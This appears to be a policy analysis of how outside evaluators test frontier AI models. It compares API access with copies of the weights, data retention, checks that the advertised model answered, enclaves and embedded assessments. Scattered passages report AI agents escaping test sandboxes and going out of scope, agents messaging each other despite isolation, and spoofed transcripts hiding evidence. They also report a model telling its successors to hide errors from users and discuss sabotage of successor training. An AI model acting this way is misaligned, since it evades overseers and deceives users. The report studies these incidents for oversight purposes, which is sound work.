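The models in these tests ran without some of the safeguards that protect the public. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Evaluators often need those safeguards off, so the test environment has to contain the model without them.

Anthropic plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors' systems more rigorously. It also thinks clearer instructions about scope would probably have prevented the internet access. Such instructions are easy to add, but they are a weak barrier compared with a blocked connection. AISI's agents went out of scope even though their prompt named the networks they could attack. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, also lists a temporary halt in training among the consequences.

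Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded human review of what models do during tests and set up a team to challenge its own security assumptions. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run. It also wants evaluators and developers to document every test's setup together, which addresses the misunderstanding that left Claude connected to the internet.

OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests. The review would also cover stop conditions (events that should make a tester end a run) and how quickly the two sides must report an incident. Such rules could have given OpenAI earlier notice of AISI's findings, though AISI did not need OpenAI's help to contain the agents.

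### Who can stop a run

With API access, either the evaluator or the developer can stop an agent. The evaluator can shut down the program that carries out the model's commands, as AISI did, and the developer can cancel the API key so the program gets no more replies. The developer can do this even if the evaluator is asleep or has lost control of its own machines.

If evaluators work on the developer's premises, the developer can also switch off the computers that run the test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site testing the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire suggests that at least one developer now considers it practical. Secure enclaves, which run agreed code on protected hardware, can divide control between developer and evaluator in other ways.

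If the evaluator has a private copy of the weights, the developer can ask for a run to be stopped, but only the evaluator can stop it. Once the weights are released publicly, nobody can stop every copy.

Giving evaluators the weights also creates a risk during tests of hacking ability, because an agent that breaks out of its test might find the file containing its own weights and copy it elsewhere. With an API, an agent that takes over the evaluator's computer still has to break into the developer's systems to get the weights. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves, but the Hugging Face incident shows that a model can break out of a test environment that its developer believed was isolated.

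One of the models in that incident was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and stopped researchers from using it. If an outside evaluator had also held a copy, OpenAI would have had to rely on the evaluator to do the same.

Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done. Cancelling Mythos 5's access would not have removed its package from the registry. The registry's own security system took the package down. Accounts and servers that an agent sets up can also remain after the run ends, so evaluators need a record of its actions to remove them.

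Being able to stop a run helps little until someone notices a problem. This took three days at AISI and about three months for the earliest Claude incidents. Developers could help by monitoring API traffic during tests, but this would also let them see the evaluator's private test questions.

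## Logs, private test questions and proof of which model was tested

An evaluator that uses an API sends every test question to the developer's server and has to trust the developer about which model answered. With a copy of the weights, the evaluator can keep the questions on its own machines and check which file it is running.

### What the server records

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all API use. According to OpenAI's documentation, the logs may contain prompts, replies and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. The company keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

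Some features also store data to work. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* lists files, batches and stored conversations among the features with their own storage rules. An evaluator who uploads a batch of test questions may therefore leave a copy outside the abuse logs.

Such records help people work out what happened after an accident. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. But noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. In October 2026, METR called on developers to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent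 tampers with the evaluator's records, the developer's log may be the only other account of the test.

### Promises not to keep the questions

The usual protection for an evaluator's questions is zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company won't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. This implies that staff can review at least some of what ordinary customers send.

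Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect. The server still reads each prompt, and automated safety checks can still run, but these checks have so far examined each interaction separately. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may become apparent only across several interactions. It is previewing Private Safety Processing, which should strengthen the checks while keeping zero data retention.

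Zero data retention would also help someone who stole an evaluator's key, because the developer would have no saved prompts to examine afterwards. METR still puts keys with zero data retention in the same security category as ordinary keys, as long as they give access only to public models.

Developers offer evaluators different terms for data retention. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a comparison based partly on a survey of companies. Anthropic said its external evaluations used zero data retention. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.AI said they neither logged nor kept evaluators' inputs and outputs, although Google's evaluators shared some of them by agreement. OpenAI offered zero data retention on request, if technically feasible. It had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July that this was not always possible before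 the release of some new models. This exception is important because it applies when evaluators are testing unreleased models.

Contracts can also limit what a developer does with the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. They treat the outputs of unreleased models, and the work evaluators produce from them, as OpenAI's confidential information. None of the excerpts restricts what OpenAI may do with an evaluator's prompts, though the full contracts might. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluator's express permission.

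| Protection | What it offers the evaluator | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The developer keeps no prompts or replies | That the developer has confirmed the setting, but not that every server follows it |
| Dedicated account | The developer can separate the test from other traffic and restrict who sees it | Which models the key opens and when it expires, but not who reads the traffic |
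| Contract | A legal claim if the developer stores the questions or trains on them | The wording, but not whether the developer complies |

An evaluator could put an invented word in its questions and check whether later models recognise it. Recognition would be strong evidence of a leak, but a developer could read the questions, or train a model on an edited version, without being detected this way.

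### What a leak does to a test

Test questions that enter a model's training data make the test less informative. Suppose a model can solve 40% of 200 questions, and its successor is no more capable but has learned the answers to 50 of them. The successor will get those 50 right and solve 60 of the other 150, for a score of 55%. In a test of dangerous abilities, this error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of behaviour, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the test situations may behave well in them and badly elsewhere.

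The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the company's API. They have sent the semi-private set to commercial APIs and accept that it could leak as a result.

A developer can also gain an advantage from knowing only the method of a test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, because it controls the server and usually knows when a test is happening. A dedicated evaluator account makes tests even easier to recognise, because it identifies all its traffic as the evaluator's.

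### Privacy for both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call the conflict between the two sides a mutual privacy problem. It exists when both of these conditions hold:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The model's owner and the evaluator each need some information that the other wants to keep private. P_M is the information the owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner needs. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator.

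The first condition is easy to meet, since evaluators can use details of training, safeguards and internal values that developers want to protect. The second is less clearly met, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that a developer may not directly need to see the test questions. But it does want to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and protecting what they learn. One way to check is to monitor their traffic.

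A security audit can also give a developer some of that assurance without revealing the evaluator's test questions. METR, for example, has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has examined the design of its security controls. The certification does not show what METR is doing with a model at a given moment.

The researchers argue that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. Shevlane's idea of uploading an analysis program has this weakness if the developer can read the program. They suggest three ways to protect both sides:

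- A trusted intermediary could see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography might one day prove that an API operator is not logging an evaluator's requests. In 2025, the researchers knew of no existing work on this.
- Protected hardware could run the test without showing either side the other's secrets. An early demonstration could run only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

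One objection is that developers can help evaluators more if they know what the evaluators are doing. After ARC audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. Their reply is a good reason to keep test questions private but a weaker one to keep the general approach secret, because a dangerous model can look safe if evaluators elicit its capabilities poorly.

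Another objection is that secret tests are hard to scrutinise. The researchers suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive fields.

### Which model answered

The model name in an API request is a label, and the developer decides which weights it refers to. A developer could give evaluators a cautious version and later sell a more capable one under the same name. It could also make a mistake, such as connecting the wrong checkpoint. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about it. This would help people compare results, but evaluators would still have to trust the developer to attach the right ID.

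The studies of substitution concern commercial services, where providers usually do it to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that might secretly use a smaller model or a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to save memory. A provider might also send requests to another version when the advertised one is busy. These studies show how well an outsider could detect substitution, but they are not evidence that leading developers deceive safety evaluators.

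Asking a model to identify itself does not work well. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family and maker, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama often defeated this check. Benchmark scores are not much better at exposing a quantized copy. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a quantized version scored 77.8%.

### Comparing two sets of answers

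A better method compares many answers from the API with answers from a trusted reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, look at whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do. They use a measure of distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two API answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

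The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two API answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an API answer match in 9. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both sources use the same model, D should be close to zero.

Chance alone can produce a small difference. To allow for this, the evaluator can combine the two sets of answers, split them randomly into two new sets and recalculate D, repeating this 1,000 times. The evaluator concludes that the sources differ if 5% or fewer of the random splits gave a D at least as large as the original.

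The main experiments used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With this many samples from each source, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarked output. Short answers keep the cost low, since 250 of them use at most 12,500 tokens.

The test also had more than a 50% chance of detecting that a small Llama model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always distinguished models from different families, but it distinguished some pairs within the Llama family only about 75% of the time.

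The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company. The researchers did not share the work with any provider before publication.

### Where the comparison fails

Substitution is much harder to detect when the provider uses another model for only some of its answers. If a fraction s of the API's answers comes from the substitute, D shrinks to s² times its full value. At 20%, D is 4% of its full value, so the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same statistical power. Cai and colleagues found that, at their sample size, the test did no better than chance against a provider that used a quantized model for 20% of its answers.

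They also got worse results than Gao and colleagues on smaller models, where the test detected the quantized copy less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from that copy. The test can raise false alarms too, because different serving software can change the output of the same weights.

Log-probabilities give a stronger signal, but the evaluator needs the reference weights to know what values to expect. The values also vary slightly with the hardware and software. A dishonest provider can defeat either method by recognising test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model.

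*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test meant to estimate what share of the answers comes from a substitute model. The experiments covered 16 models. Like the earlier methods, the test needs reference answers from each model.

Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of an unreleased closed model. The evaluator can instead save the model's answers before release and compare them with answers from the public API afterwards. It should collect the second set through an ordinary customer account, in case the developer treats the evaluator's account differently. But the public version may have a new system prompt or filters, which could change the answers even if the weights are the same. A fair comparison therefore needs a pre-release endpoint with the same settings as the product.

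Passing the test does not prove that the models are identical. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, used model equality testing and warned that it covers only the sampled answers. A developer could change how a model responds to questions about pathogens without noticeably changing how it continues a Wikipedia paragraph. An evaluator worried about biological weapons should therefore include prompts on that subject.

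### What a hash proves

An evaluator with a copy of the weights can calculate the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that identifies it. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and making another file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the developer publishes its model's hash, the evaluator can confirm that it has received exactly that file.

The developer can give the evaluator a hash of the model's weights, but the evaluator can't see through an API which weights the server has loaded. In principle, the server could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, showing that it came from weights with that hash. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, and Llama 2 70B has about 1,000 times as many. Protected hardware is faster, but the developer has to install it, and the evaluator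 has to trust its manufacturer.

Checking the hash proves only which file the evaluator tested, even if the evaluator does the check itself. The developer can load a different file on the day of release. It can also deploy the same file with a new system prompt, more tools or another sampling method, and any of these may change what the model can do. To show that the public is using the tested model, someone has to check the servers after release as well as the file beforehand.

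A hash can also be too strict. Rounding the weights changes the hash completely, although the rounded model may behave almost the same. A mismatch therefore shows that the file has changed but not whether the change matters.

### Testing the same model again

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need stable access to the same model, even after the developer releases updates. Such access makes independent replication possible and prevents developers from publishing only their best runs.

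Proving which model was tested is difficult for pre-release tests because the tested checkpoint may never become a public product. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic then tried to reproduce them on early and final versions of the model. This is useful, but the developer itself ran the check on the final version.

AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are available earlier and similar enough to the final one. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that how to define this similarity is an open scientific question. Model equality testing could help by showing whether the models' answers differ, but a small difference on ordinary prompts would not rule out a large difference in a dangerous ability.

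Once a developer withdraws a checkpoint, evaluators can reread the saved transcripts but cannot retest the model if they later discover a faulty task or a better way to elicit an ability. With a copy of the weights, they could run a new test years later and see whether the original result was a false negative.

A repeated test may still not match the original word for word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to API services and to their own copies of two open models, using settings that always selected the most likely token. No answer from an API exactly matched the local one. Evaluators who want to repeat a test closely should keep the serving software, settings and scaffold as well as the weights.

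Keeping the weights for years also gives thieves more time to steal them. It would be safer for the developer to archive the tested checkpoint and agree to rerun it on request. If an evaluator had calculated the checkpoint's hash at the time of the test, an inspector could later compare it with the archived file's hash to confirm that the developer had kept the right checkpoint.

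## Arrangements between an API and a copy of the weights

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let evaluators do much more than send prompts. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when evaluators can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. A developer can offer some or all of this access through remote tools, secure enclaves, supervised visits, or placements inside the company lasting weeks or months. By late 2026, evaluators had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, while remote tools and enclaves for studying closed models were still mostly proposals.

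### Remote tools

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model recognises tests without saying so. They could write 10,000 short texts, half describing tests and half describing ordinary work, and train a probe to distinguish the two using the activations at one layer. With a remote tool, the evaluator uploads the texts and names the layer, and the developer's server runs the model and records the activations.

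The developer then has to decide whether to send back the activations, the finished probe, or just the probe's accuracy on new texts. For 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each and a layer 8,192 numbers wide, the activations come to about 41 billion numbers, or 82 gigabytes at two bytes each. The probe takes up 16 kilobytes. The accuracy is a single figure and may be all the evaluator needs.

Even summary figures can leak information. Suppose the tool returns the average activation over many texts but not the activation for a single text. The average over 1,000 texts is 0.500, and adding one more text raises it to 0.502. The evaluator can then calculate the extra text's activation as 1,001 × 0.502 − 1,000 × 0.500, or about 2.5.

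Differential privacy, which Tlaie and Farrell include among their safeguards, prevents this by adding random noise to the results. Noise of about 0.01 would hardly change either average, but it would cause an error of about 14 in the figure calculated from them. An evaluator could repeat the request and average out the noise, so the developer also has to limit requests.

Remote analysis is slow when something goes wrong, because the evaluator can't look at the raw data to find out why. The developer also has to check any program the evaluator uploads. As in an ordinary API test, the developer sees the evaluator's texts.

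A developer could start by giving testers access to a single layer. According to Tlaie and Farrell, sparse autoencoders and steering can work with information about individual layers, but tracing a behaviour through a circuit of connected parts requires broader access.

### Secure enclaves

In a secure enclave, the chip encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Before anyone sends secret data, the chip issues an attestation, a signed message containing a hash of the program it has loaded.

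For the probe, the developer and evaluator would first agree on the analysis program. The developer would check that the hash in the attestation matched that program, then send the encrypted weights. The evaluator would make the same check and send the texts. The enclave would train the probe, release its accuracy and delete everything else.

Tlaie and Farrell sort the technical safeguards for remote evaluations into five groups. Applied to the probe, each group answers a different question:

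| Safeguard | Question about the probe |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Can the machine use the weights and texts without showing them to the other side? |
| Output privacy | Can anyone learn secrets about the model from the results? |
| Input verification | Did the developer load the right model? |
| Output verification | Did the accuracy figure come from the agreed program? |
| Flow governance | Who has to agree before a result leaves the machine? |

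An enclave deals well with input privacy and output verification. It can also check that the model's weights match a hash, if the developer has given the evaluator one. But it does not make the results safe to release, because an agreed program could still return too much information.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a fuller system. It combines protected hardware with a standard interface that gives evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing the raw parameters. A controlled exit limits how much information can leave. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each of which distributes trust differently. This matters partly because whoever has physical possession of a machine has more opportunity to tamper with it.

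According to the paper, the protected hardware is ready for production use, but the interface evaluators would work with is a design that someone still has to build and test. The paper suggests a small pilot facility as the next step.

Enclaves would suit fixed tests better than exploratory research. Any change to the program changes its hash, so both sides would have to approve the program again, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar model may change it dozens of times. A standard interface could reduce the delays from repeated approval if the two sides approved a set of operations in advance. A flaw in the hardware could still expose both the weights and the test questions.

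### Supervised work on site

Visits require no new technology. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

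OpenAI received a 61-page report. OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

These precautions make it hard to take files away, but visitors can still remember what they read. Evaluators on short visits also depend on what the developer has ready.

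METR and Redwood had this difficulty when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which took six days instead of the two they had planned. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set.

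There was also too much material for a few people to read. The magazine Mother Jones quotes the investigators acknowledging that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'.

METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they also said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Better contract terms would not remove that pressure as long as developers can choose whether to invite anyone.

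### Why evaluators want a desk inside

Embedded evaluators stay longer than visitors and have wider access to internal systems and staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that the risks depend partly on how developers use and govern their models internally, which testing through an API does not show. GovAI wants embedded evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. It recommends continuous work, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

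Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made a similar case that month. It argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that a misaligned model might sabotage its successor's training before its own public release. This is a strong argument for testing earlier, but on its own it does not show that evaluators need to work inside the company, since a developer could offer early checkpoints through an API. Apollo's stronger point is that safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and on how staff respond to warnings.

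METR had already examined Anthropic in a way that took fewer resources, by reviewing its risk reports. For its 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted report and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

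METR thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that is not available before a model's release.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI accepted the principle of "editorial independence" days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems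 before assessors publish them.

The private negotiations were more difficult. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

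Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said it let evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

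These replies leave much of Reuters' account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports, and Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. A company that can redact only confidential information can therefore still remove the evidence behind a finding.

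More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

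| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's team has office space, company computers and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

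Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer visit to OpenAI, where the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently.

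Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but not the balance of power, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working out an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

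METR has since published reviews of two other parts of the August report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated AI research (5 November). In both, METR assessed a document that Anthropic wrote before it announced the new access, so they resemble METR's earlier reviews more than an investigation METR chose itself.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the four organisations would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

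| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
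| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models, which it studies with its own interpretability platform |

Apollo Research has the longest announced assignment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims that Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make, set out earlier in its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it.

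Evaluators cannot settle the claim about training through an API. OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from the user. An evaluator might want to know whether training rewarded this concealment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning, and be able to query checkpoints from partway through training.

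With these records, Apollo could take a task that the model attempted many times and compare the attempts in which it made a mistake. Suppose the model's average reward was 0.7 when it hid the mistake and 0.3 when it admitted it. Training would then have pushed the model towards hiding mistakes. If Apollo compared attempts at different tasks instead, hiding mistakes might seem to raise the reward only because the model did it more often on easy tasks. Apollo could also query earlier and later checkpoints to see whether the model hid mistakes more often as training went on. A copy of the final weights would not be enough for this analysis, because it contains no record of the rewards.

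Under Apollo's terms, a request for data must concern an agreed claim, model and period. OpenAI can withhold data for security or intellectual property reasons, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because it might be unfavourable. If Apollo needs an engineer to explain how the rewards worked, it can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates.

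According to terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers might therefore learn, for example, that training rewarded concealment without seeing the figures that show it.

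Transluce's assignment is shorter, lasting six weeks from early December, and is unpaid, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a serious restriction, because one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators is that a model could cause harm before its release. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions.

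METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. There is only a preliminary agreement for a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work, and mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker as an independent check on the company.

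### How far this falls short of employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises the whole programme on the same grounds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because it shows evaluators what they have overlooked.

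The rules for those conversations could also discourage employees from raising concerns privately. If a person whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Their dismissal gives them a reason to be critical, but they also saw firsthand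 how the company dealt with evaluators.

OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it does not explain why the terms are so much narrower than what Altman promised. Anthropic faced the same problem and announced broader access for METR a month earlier. OpenAI's agreements improve on the summer visit in one way, by letting Apollo and Transluce tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

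### Where the weights stay

None of the published terms gives an evaluator a copy of the weights. Anthropic withholds even its models' architecture from METR's embedded team. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo can send prompts to checkpoints, which is the same kind of access an API provides, although few outsiders would see those versions. Goodfire's analysis of model internals, the clearest case of white-box work, takes place within OpenAI.

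The agreements therefore tell evaluators more about how a company trains and monitors its models than about the models' internal workings.

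## Who gets access, and what laws and standards require

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the evaluators who now work inside their offices, just as they choose who gets API access to an unreleased model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the developer selecting them, agreeing to their questions or approving their report.

### Tests without permission

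In 2025, METR tested several models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). It judged that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the leading models of late 2024.

CAISI downloaded the weights of three DeepSeek models, ran them on its own servers and compared them with American models. It published the results at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A developer that controlled access could have refused the test or asked to approve the report.

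CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and was comparing a Chinese company's models with those of American rivals, so its independence from DeepSeek did not make it neutral. But people who doubt the result can download the same weights and run similar tests. To check a closed model, they would need an account from the company that made it.

A group that downloads a model's weights has only the file and whatever the developer has published about the model, and does not get the developer's cooperation.

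### The case for open weights

Much of the evidence on how to test models comes from models with open weights. AISI's sandbagging game, the 56 models in AuditBench and the unlearning experiments all used versions of Meta's Llama. If every developer kept its weights private, outsiders would need the companies' permission even to develop methods for testing models.

Open weights also allow more people to look for faults. Suppose each group of testers has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault. If the developer chose two groups, there would be a 51% chance that at least one would find it. With ten groups, the chance would be 97%. This assumes the groups work independently. If all ten use the same benchmark, they may all miss the same fault.

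Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They distinguish between controlling a test's design and controlling the computers, funding and model access needed to run it. Teams that controlled only the design were never more than partially independent. This finding follows partly from the paper's definition, which counts evaluators as independent only if they can also keep testing without risking their access. The finding still applies to anyone who tests through an API, because the developer can end the work by cancelling the key.

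Publishing the weights removes that risk, but running the model still costs money. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. A group without its own hardware may find a free API account more useful than weights it cannot run.

The main objection to relying on open weights is that the tests come too late. CAISI published its findings more than eight months after DeepSeek released R1. If CAISI had found that the model could help people build a biological weapon, neither DeepSeek nor the US government could have recalled the copies. The argument for open weights is therefore strongest for models whose worst likely misuse is tolerable, and developers need to establish that it is tolerable before they release the weights.

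If the developer first offers the model through an API, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, everyone else can check the early testers' conclusions once the weights are public.

### What depending on the developer does to evaluators

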